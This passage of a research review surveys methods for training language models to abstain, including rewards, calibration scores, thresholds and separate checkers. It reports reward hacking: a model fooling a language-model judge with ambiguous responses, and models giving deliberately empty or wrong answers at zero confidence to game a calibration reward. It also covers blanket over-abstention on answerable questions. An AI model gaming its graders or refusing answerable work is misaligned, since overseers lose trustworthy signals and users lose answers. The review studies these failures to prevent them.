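| Subjective | 74.8 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

TIAR scored higher in four of six categories for each model, but most of the gaps are tiny. The biggest gap, Qwen's drop on questions that nobody can answer, comes from about four extra unjustified abstentions. According to the paper's abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the paper's results it is best or tied for best among five training methods in two categories for Llama and three for Qwen.

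TIAR did not increase correct answers either. Llama's average accuracy over the full benchmark was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the plain ternary reward. Each result comes from one training run of only 20 steps, and the runs seem to vary a lot. On the out-of-date information set, accuracy was 54% with w = 0, 37% with w = 0.3 and 56% with w = 0.5. Pan and colleagues think a small weight destabilizes training, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the drop at w = 0.3.

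### Setting the reward from estimated ability

For their search agent, Zhang, Fan and colleagues give each question its own reward for abstaining. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention gets the question right. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention starts at

R = 1 − p^γ

where p is the measured success rate, with a minimum of 5%, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Lower values of γ make abstaining less attractive. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time, 0.24 at 25% and 0.02 at 90%. If the estimates are accurate, answering is worthwhile above about 25%. With γ = 1 the threshold is 50%.

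A second adjustment depends on how often the model abstains. The target abstention rate is the average of R over a batch of questions. If the model abstains more often than that, the reward for abstaining drops. When the model abstains on every question, the reward reaches −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. The researchers smooth this correction over several training steps so that one unusual batch doesn't change the reward much.

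The adjustable reward prevented total refusal in the hardest test, where Qwen2.5 7B started reinforcement learning without a supervised phase. In that setting, a fixed abstention reward of just 0.05 had made the model abstain on nearly everything. With the adjustable reward and γ = 0.2, it answered 45.9% of questions correctly and 29.5% wrongly, and abstained on 24.6%. Compared with giving no reward for abstaining, wrong answers fell by 19.5 percentage points and correct answers by 3.4.

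The advantage was smaller for models that had first imitated successful searches. The plain ternary reward is equivalent to a fixed abstention reward of 0.5 on this scale. The researchers tested values above and below 0.5, but not 0.5 itself. Wrong answers and truthfulness scores are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score |
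|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | +21.5 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | +27.6 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | +29.7 |
| Adjustable, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | +25.0 |
| Adjustable, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | +27.4 |
| Adjustable, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | +29.9 |

With γ = 0.2, the model's rate of correct answers was 4.1 points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.2, while its error rate was only 0.6 points higher. This is the best evidence among these methods that adjusting the reward can keep more correct answers at almost the same error rate. At the more cautious settings, correct answers and errors rose by about the same amount.

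The batch correction works like a quota, so it can reward the model for abstaining on questions it should answer. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on every question and γ is 1. It should answer them all, but the target abstention rate is 40%. If it never abstains, the correction raises the reward for abstaining to 1, the same as for a correct answer. The main experiments don't test the two adjustments separately, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit depends on the batch correction.

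### Preventing collapse without estimating ability

Arora and colleagues change the training objective instead of adjusting the reward for each question. For each problem, they maximize

(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log P(not wrong)

where c is between 0 and 1 and a higher value makes the model more cautious. The logarithm of P(correct) falls without limit as correct answers disappear, so the objective strongly favors keeping some.

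To see how this helps, suppose a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer, and c is 0.4. If the answer is correct, its advantage is +0.525, the same as under ordinary rewards (1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer) before division by the standard deviation. If the answer is wrong, its advantage is −0.05 instead of −0.35. These figures leave out a small smoothing constant. When answers are rare, training thus favors answering any problem the model gets right more than about 9% of the time, compared with 40% under the ordinary rewards. A correct answer still has to appear in the sample, so the signal remains weak once answers have almost vanished.

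In exchange, the objective allows more wrong answers. If a model is right on only 20% of its attempts at a problem and c is 0.8, the exact objective is highest when the model answers a quarter of the time, while the ordinary reward is highest when it never answers.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting nevertheless cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% compared with training for correct answers alone, and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 points. In the maze, the researchers also tried tying the reward for the safe square to the network's current success rate. This worked better than a fixed reward but led to fewer successes and more failures than the new objective.

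### Estimates that change during training

Except for Arora and colleagues' objective, these methods reintroduce an estimate of which questions the model can answer, which abstention labels already included. They differ mainly in when they make this estimate.

| Method | Estimate of what the model knows | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention labels | Attempts made before training | Never |
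| KARL | Whether any of eight current responses is correct | Each time the question comes up |
| TIAR | Share of current attempts that are correct | Each time the question comes up |
| Search-agent reward | Success rate before abstention training | Never for each question, but the batch correction changes |
| Arora and colleagues | None | – |

KARL is especially close to supervised labeling. It treats a question as unknown when eight attempts all fail, and Yang and colleagues applied the same rule to ten attempts. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, KARL's rule counts it as unknown 43% of the time and theirs does so 35% of the time. KARL repeats the test during training and uses the result to reward the model's responses, so it can replace a bad estimate later. All three estimates still require an answer key or a reliable judge.

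Using a language model as the judge can also create a loophole. Gao and colleagues found that when the judge alone decided whether a response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as either an answer or an admission of uncertainty. They now check for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

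Updating the estimates makes sense when labels go out of date, but these experiments don't establish that it is what helps. The search-agent method has the clearest success in preventing total refusal, yet it never updates its estimate for an individual question. Gao and colleagues did not measure the value of updating directly by comparing KARL with a version that keeps its first verdict on each question.

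## Is it better to train a confidence score and decide afterwards?

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Software then shows "I don't know" in place of any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Developers can change the threshold without retraining, and the model can't learn to abstain too often because it always answers during training. In small models, rewarding accurate confidence makes it much more accurate and loses few correct answers, provided that the reward for correct answers is large enough. But in two comparisons on mathematics, models trained to abstain did better than models that used a confidence threshold.

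### Rewards for honest confidence

This kind of training needs a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best, on average, when the model states its true chance of being right. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, while stating 50% or 90% gives 0.25. If the score used the absolute difference instead of its square, the model would do best by stating 100% for this answer.

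Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error from the ordinary reward for correctness:

R = y − (q − y)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives each answer a reward of y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

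RLCR is closely related to the ternary reward. Suppose the software shows an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds a threshold t, and the score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a hidden one. Averaging that score over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward, so training with RLCR is like training for every error penalty at once. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, apart from fixed bonuses, any reward that encourages both honest confidence and the best possible answer is a weighted average of ternary rewards with different thresholds.

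### What the training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. They took the training questions from HotpotQA and removed some of the passages needed to answer them. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then a number for its confidence.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, calibration error and ranking score. Calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The ranking score, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

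| Training | HotpotQA | Average of six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% / 0.31 / 0.61 | 54% / 0.35 / 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

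After training with a binary reward, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence on nearly every question. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The improvement was smaller for Qwen3 8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

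For the abstention training row, the researchers told the model to answer every question, then measured its confidence, which its training had never rewarded. The row therefore doesn't measure how well the model abstains.

The results on other question sets show the limits of using a threshold. The calibration error there is 0.21, so if a user asks only for answers with at least 80% confidence, far fewer than 80% of them may be right. The ranking score is 0.68, which means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence about a third of the time. Any threshold strict enough to hide most errors will therefore hide many right answers too.

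Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip the analysis at test time, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the binary-trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

One variant of RLCR added a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning on mathematics, using 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The ranking score on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

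*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward. A right answer with confidence q receives log q, and a wrong one receives log(1 − q). This is also a proper scoring rule, but it punishes overconfidence much more severely than squared error does. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under squared error. At 100% the loss would be infinite, so the method keeps confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when computing the reward.

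This method trains only the confidence score. The model first writes an answer, which the program treats as fixed, and then rates its confidence with a whole number from 0 to 10, which earns the reward. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and the ranking score rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Without further training, the same model's calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11. On a set of common-sense questions, the error stayed at about 0.29, though the ranking score rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

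### How a model can game the calibration term

When the calibration term also affects the answer, a model can improve its calibration score by giving a worse answer. Training only the confidence prevents this. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 40% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and states 40% confidence, its average squared error is 0.24. If it writes something certain to be wrong and states 0%, its squared error is zero.

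A reward for correctness can offset this only if it is large enough. The table shows the average reward for giving an answer that has a 40% or 90% chance of being right and reporting that chance honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all of these rewards, so a negative number means the model would earn more by answering wrong on purpose.

| Reward | 40% chance of being right | 90% chance of being right |
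|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness, minus squared error (RLCR) | +0.16 | +0.81 |
| Correctness, minus twice the squared error | −0.08 | +0.72 |
| Correctness, plus the logarithmic reward | −0.27 | +0.57 |

With a penalty of twice the squared error, saying "I don't know" is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic reward, the threshold is about 65%.

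Damani and colleagues confirmed the extreme case by taking a model already trained for accuracy and rewarding its whole response for calibration alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ranking score was 0.53, well below the 0.69 they got by training answers and confidence together.

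Combining correctness with the logarithmic reward caused less trouble on HotpotQA than in an artificial guessing game with five options. In the game, the model gave up on nearly every question, while the squared-error version guessed right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version kept an accuracy of 59.5%, which left open whether the problem would occur on ordinary questions.

Tan and colleagues showed that it does. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with a range of rewards on mathematics and on HotpotQA questions with two passages removed. The table below gives the percentage answered correctly for easy questions, where the model still had the passages it needed, and hard questions, which lacked relevant passages.

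| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness, minus squared error | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness, minus twice the squared error | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness, plus the logarithmic reward | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

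Doubling the squared error removed about a sixth of the right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. The model mainly gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right, as expected from the arithmetic. By the end of training, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

In effect, the model had learned to abstain. "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, and because the squared error is doubled, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. The ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1 has the same break-even point. The total collapse on DeepMath, where the model trained only for correctness solved between 39% and 53% of problems depending on difficulty, resembles the blanket refusal that ternary rewards can cause. Deciding afterwards whether to answer therefore doesn't prevent collapse if the training reward still makes abstaining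 worthwhile.

RLCR's formula, which uses equal weights, avoided this and lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy on any set compared with training for correctness alone. The logarithmic reward also became safe when Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about a fifth, because giving up then has no benefit at any confidence above half a percent. But a formula that passes the theoretical test can still reduce accuracy. One such reward, which resembles half the RLCR reward at low confidence and the logarithmic reward near full confidence, left accuracy on hard DeepMath problems at 29.2%, more than 12 points lower than training for correctness alone.

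Proper scoring rules also differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models generally erred in the intended direction. A developer who worries more about wrong answers than about withheld correct ones could choose a reward that favors underconfidence, though adjusting the threshold is simpler.

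### Why correctness may need more weight than calibration

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, by Che and colleagues, recommends a confidence reward as the remedy for blanket refusal, with one change to the RLCR formula. They multiply the reward for correctness by a weight α. If the model is right with probability p and states confidence c, its average reward, leaving out a constant, is

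αp − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

To see whether training encourages better answers, hold c fixed and ask how much the reward rises as p rises. The rate is

α − 1 + 2c.

With no reward for correctness (α = 0), an honest model has c = p, so the rate is 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below 50%, so training makes answers to hard questions worse. With equal weights (α = 1), the rate is 2c, which is never negative but is zero when the stated confidence is zero. A right answer then earns 1 for correctness and loses 1 for its squared error, leaving 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the answers are always wrong, a confidence of zero is also honest, so the model has no incentive to change its answers or its confidence. With any α above 1, the rate is always positive, even at zero confidence.

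With equal weights (α = 1), the best policy is still to answer as well as possible and report confidence honestly. The extra weight matters only for a model that has drifted close to zero accuracy and zero confidence, and neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report such a drift in their equal-weight runs. A larger weight is still a reasonable precaution, since it leaves the incentive for honest confidence unchanged.

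Che and colleagues used α = 2 on the same mix of easy and hard questions that had made models refuse everything under a ternary reward. The answering threshold was again about 82%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% over three runs, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

These results are encouraging about unnecessary abstention but less informative about errors. In the 1.5B runs, the starting coverage of 47% was on easy questions that the model could already get right more than 90% of the time. The 7B figures must also describe mainly easy questions, since four-fifths of the training mix was chosen to be hard. High coverage on easy questions means that users still get the answers the model knows, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the threshold would let through on hard ones.

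The researchers measured confidence in these runs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state after it has processed the question. They did not test stated confidence, and they cite evidence that it depends more on how committed a model is to an answer than on whether the answer is right. The probe was the weak point at 1.5B, where it initially hid more than half of the easy questions.

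In the simulation where a model trained with the option to abstain never answered, training a confidence score and applying a threshold afterwards achieved 97% of the best possible score when the model had a good internal signal of its own accuracy. The simulation also suggests that the threshold should be kept out of training. When the researchers stopped scoring differences in confidence below the threshold, the learned confidence settled at the threshold and the results got worse.

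### Two comparisons that favor direct abstention

Two groups found, in tests on mathematics, that models that had successfully learned to abstain beat models with a confidence threshold. Neither the RLCR experiments nor those of Che and colleagues show the reverse.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR-style model on the MATH problem set and showed its answer only when its stated confidence reached the answering threshold for each error penalty. They compared it with their models trained to abstain at fixed penalties. With no error penalty, the two approaches scored equally well. At every other penalty, the abstention models scored higher, most clearly at high ones.

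The connection between RLCR and the average over all thresholds helps explain this. Suppose an answer has an 88% chance of being right and the model states 95%. Under RLCR, that mistake lowers the average reward by only about 0.005 points, the square of 0.07. But with an error penalty of 10, the answering threshold is about 91%, so the software shows an answer it should have hidden and loses 0.32 points on average. Because RLCR trains for all thresholds at once, a small error near the one that matters hardly affects training. A model trained with λ = 10 learns that one decision directly. Mohamadi and colleagues make a similar point by citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem on the way to a narrower one.

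The comparison gives direct abstention an advantage by using a separate abstention model for each penalty but a single RLCR model for all of them. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried to make one abstention model follow a stated penalty, its behavior barely changed. A developer serving users with different thresholds would therefore have to train and store several models to get the reported benefit.

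Arora and colleagues avoided that limitation. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and 4B on mathematics with their objective based on the logarithms of success and of avoiding errors. Each problem came with one of five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to a warning against guessing, and the training objective changed to match. They then compared their model with an RLCR model at many thresholds. For both model sizes, their model got more problems right at a lower error rate across the whole range.

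Some of that advantage may have nothing to do with abstention. Even at the least cautious setting, the objective maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, which puts more weight on problems the model rarely solves. RLCR uses the ordinary average of the success rate. A fairer test would add a confidence score to a model trained with the logarithmic objective, to separate gains in problem solving from gains in deciding when to answer.

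The instructions also affected the model's responses to questions outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other subjects, the 4B model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. A standard instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.59.

A confidence score may not be enough for tasks with several steps. In Minesweeper, the player has to decide before each move whether to take a risk, and every move changes what the player knows. A single confidence score given with the finished answer comes too late to prevent a mistake, so Arora and colleagues had no RLCR result to compare with their method in that game.

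Damani and colleagues are concerned that once a model learns to abstain on difficult questions, it may stop attempting them and lose the chance to improve. Their HotpotQA results show little sign of this, since the model trained with an abstention reward matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.1% when they made it answer.

### Training a separate checker

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a checker to predict whether each answer is right. This is supervised learning, but the labels are "right" and "wrong" instead of "I don't know". The answering model doesn't learn to imitate abstentions, and bad labels can't damage its knowledge.

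Terven and colleagues compared a checker with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B. The model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong by matching it against the reference answers. To make the checker, they added a small set of weights to a copy of the model and trained only those weights on the 8,000 marked answers to judge whether an answer was true. They then used 500 other questions to convert the checker's judgements into probabilities. The software showed an answer only if its probability of being true exceeded the user's threshold.

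The baseline was a filter that asked the untrained model whether its own answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability in the same way. The researchers also trained four reinforcement learning variants that could abstain directly. These differed in how many responses they compared at once and how the threshold varied during training. The researchers trained the checker and each variant three times.

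The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Scores use the same points as above (1 − t, −t and 0 at each threshold t). The share of all questions answered correctly is calculated from the other columns.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among answers | Correct, all questions | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45.3% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
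| Groups of four, one threshold per question | 27.5% | 28.7% | 19.6% | −0.009 | −0.038 |
| Groups of eight, one threshold per question | 31.0% | 25.7% | 23.0% | −0.001 | −0.036 |
| Groups of eight, three thresholds per question | 27.6% | 22.1% | 21.5% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Groups of eight, fixed threshold in the reward | 46.3% | 31.0% | 31.9% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Filter using the untrained model | 20.2% | 23.0% | 15.6% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
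| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26.4% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the checker raised coverage from the filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Its score was higher in all three runs, and the 99% confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero. At the 65% threshold, the two methods showed about the same number of answers, but 16.2% of the checker's were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 85%, the filter showed only two of 2,000 answers, while the checker showed about a fifth of them, with 88.7% of those correct.

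The checker had learned to recognize signs of error that the untrained model's judgement missed. A simpler model that could only rescale the original filter's score did no better than the filter when trained on the same 8,000 labels, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more labels.

The differences among the four reinforcement learning variants were inconclusive. The variant that used groups of eight and one threshold per question gives the clearest comparison with the checker. Its coverage was almost the same, at 31.0%, but more of its answers were wrong (25.7%). This is good evidence that the checker was the better choice within this training budget.

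This result isn't good evidence that checkers beat reinforcement learning in general. To save time, the researchers cut the reinforcement learning runs to 504 questions, while the checker trained on 2,000. The reinforcement learning variants also had no supervised phase. Each checker run took about 40 minutes, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement learning run, although preparing the checker's examples took nearly two more hours.

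Terven and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on "I don't know" answers either, so their experiment can't show whether labels work better for training a checker than for teaching abstention. They also did not test a model trained to state its confidence.

The checker did much worse on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without documents. Its average score of −0.012 beat the filter's but was below the 0 earned by always abstaining. Only 54% of the answers it showed were right at the 65% threshold, and 66% at the 85% threshold. It still ranked answers fairly well, with a ranking score of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the filter, but the probabilities it had learned on TriviaQA were far too high for the new questions.

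Adjusting those probabilities on NQ-Open questions would probably have prevented most of the loss but gained little. The answers that passed the checker's 85% cutoff were right just often enough to break even at a true threshold of 65%, and they made up only 4.3% of the questions.

Strict marking explains part of the poor result. The researchers reviewed 150 responses by hand, with help from ChatGPT, and found 40 correct ones that automatic matching had marked wrong. Correcting these hardly changed the checker's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the corrections raised the checker's score to −0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the checker may be no worse than always abstaining.

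In the two earlier studies, checkers also transferred less well than stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier was almost as good as RLCR on HotpotQA and ranked answers better on mathematics, scoring 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR without a supervised phase. But RLCR did better on unfamiliar question sets after either kind of training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that a supervised probe matched their method's calibration on TriviaQA but ranked answers to medical questions less well, scoring 0.55 against 0.66.

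Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, uses the same internal knowledge for the answer and the confidence, and has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves. The first explanation has some support, because when the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, its calibration error on the unfamiliar sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly above the classifier's 0.24. Their classifier also required running a second 7-billion-parameter model on every answer, whereas a model that states its own confidence only has to write a little more text.

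## Do the results hold for other questions and for larger models?

Admitting that you lack a fact and noticing that a question has no answer are different skills, and there is little evidence on how well training a model in one carries over to the other. Ordinary reasoning training makes models worse at noticing unanswerable questions, but including some of these questions in reinforcement learning restores most of the lost abstention. The best current models score far higher on factual tests that penalize errors than the best models of 2025 did. Some improved mainly by abstaining more and others by knowing more, but we can't tell from their scores whether labels or rewards taught them to abstain.

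### Two reasons to abstain

A model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact that some people know, such as a stranger's birthday. The question may also have no answer because it rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

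Labels are easier to make for questions with no answer. A person can mark the prednisone question as unanswerable without knowing anything about the model, and the label stays correct however much the model learns. Schulman's objection that labelers can't see what a model knows doesn't apply to these questions.

Rewards are also simpler for unanswerable questions. Every definite answer is wrong, so any penalty for errors makes abstaining the better response. Even an ordinary binary reward doesn't favor answering, because it gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. If ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model stop abstaining on these questions, the cause is probably the answerable questions in its training, where guessing sometimes earns a reward.

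But a model could learn to spot missing information without learning to say "I don't know" when a question is answerable but too hard for it. The Abstain-R1 reward, for example, teaches a model to spot missing information but to guess at questions that are too hard.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Most of the questions that call for abstention are ones nobody could answer as asked, rather than ones a particular model lacks the knowledge to answer. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

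Larger models were no better at abstaining. Average recall hardly differed between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that gave more correct answers were not consistently better at abstaining either.

Reasoning training lowered recall by 24% on average, and recall fell even on mathematics and science. The researchers found this by comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its recall on unanswerable math problems either stayed the same or dropped.

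Both models in this comparison learned to reason by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek R1, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides clearer evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased recall, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct responses, reduced it. Recall on questions with missing context, however, had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the supervised data contained too few such questions.

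The models often seem to detect that a question can't be answered. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, and s1.1 sometimes invented the missing information and continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unjustified abstentions. If models already detect many unanswerable questions, teaching them to abstain on those questions may not take much data.

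### Adding unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40,000 competition math problems using PPO and an ordinary binary reward. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The training cut the abstention rate of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%.

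They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a number the solver needs or making a condition vague. On these problems, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other response earned 0. The method therefore combines labels with rewards, since labels mark the unanswerable problems and reinforcement learning rewards the matching response.

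The table compares the two kinds of training. Accuracy is a simple average over five sets of answerable math problems, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable math: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Abstained, unanswerable factual: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Math accuracy: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
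| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

A 10% share of unanswerable problems was enough to make the three larger models abstain on most unanswerable questions, and their accuracy fell by two to four points. The smallest model needed a 30% share. At 50%, the average accuracy of both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama was about ten points lower than with no unanswerable problems.

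Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty labels. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and judged that o3-mini had made 87% of them properly unanswerable. Training on the rest may have rewarded the model for abstaining on problems it could solve.

Abstention carried over from mathematics to facts, but the factual test consists of questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. The result shows that the models can spot unanswerable questions in a new subject. It doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because the test doesn't check whether they admit to not knowing a fact. A model that abstained on every factual question would score 100%. The reward didn't teach the models to admit to not knowing either, since "I don't know" earned the same as a wrong answer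 on any problem that had a solution.

### Does training on missing facts carry over?

Pan and colleagues tested the opposite direction, training models on facts they don't know and testing them on questions with no answer. To compare TIAR with older methods, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with labels and with rewards on 656 factual questions from CRAG, all of which have answers, then tested them on AbstentionBench. The table averages the six datasets they chose to represent the benchmark's categories. F1 measures abstention, and accuracy covers questions with a reference answer.

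| Training on CRAG | Llama: F1 | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: F1 | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, 256-attempt labels | 75.1 | 65.1% | 85.6 | 93.9% |
| RFT, same labels with the model's own reasoning | 77.8 | 67.3% | 81.1 | 83.0% |
| DPO | 76.4 | 64.7% | 85.3 | 93.0% |
| Plain ternary reward | 77.8 | 70.7% | 86.0 | 94.6% |

The ternary reward matched or beat the labels on every measure, but most of the margins were small, and each result comes from a single training run. Its clearest advantage was in Llama's accuracy, which was 5.6 points higher than with R-Tuning. This agrees with the direct comparisons on factual questions, where rewards also kept more correct answers. Rewards and labels differ little in how well they teach models to recognize unanswerable questions.

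Pan and colleagues don't include the untrained models in this comparison, so the F1 scores can't show whether training on missing facts helped the models recognize unanswerable questions or whether they could already do so.

One result conflicts with earlier evidence against labels. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, R-Tuning on CRAG made Llama abstain on 91% of ordinary school math problems. Pan and colleagues applied the same label rule to the same model and data, but their version answered 86% of the solvable word problems correctly, and 99% of its abstentions on that dataset were on problems with no answer. Abstention labels therefore don't always cause the high abstention rate that Wei and colleagues found, which must depend on details of the training or the test.

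Arora and colleagues' reward-trained model gives somewhat better evidence that abstention carries over to other kinds of questions. It was trained only on mathematics, but at its most cautious setting it had a higher F1 on AbstentionBench than a standard model of the same size.

The evidence on labels is harder to interpret. Models trained with R-Tuning-R or on Jain and colleagues' labels also declined new kinds of question, but some of these were ordinary exam and trivia questions.

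### "I don't know" and refusing a harmful request

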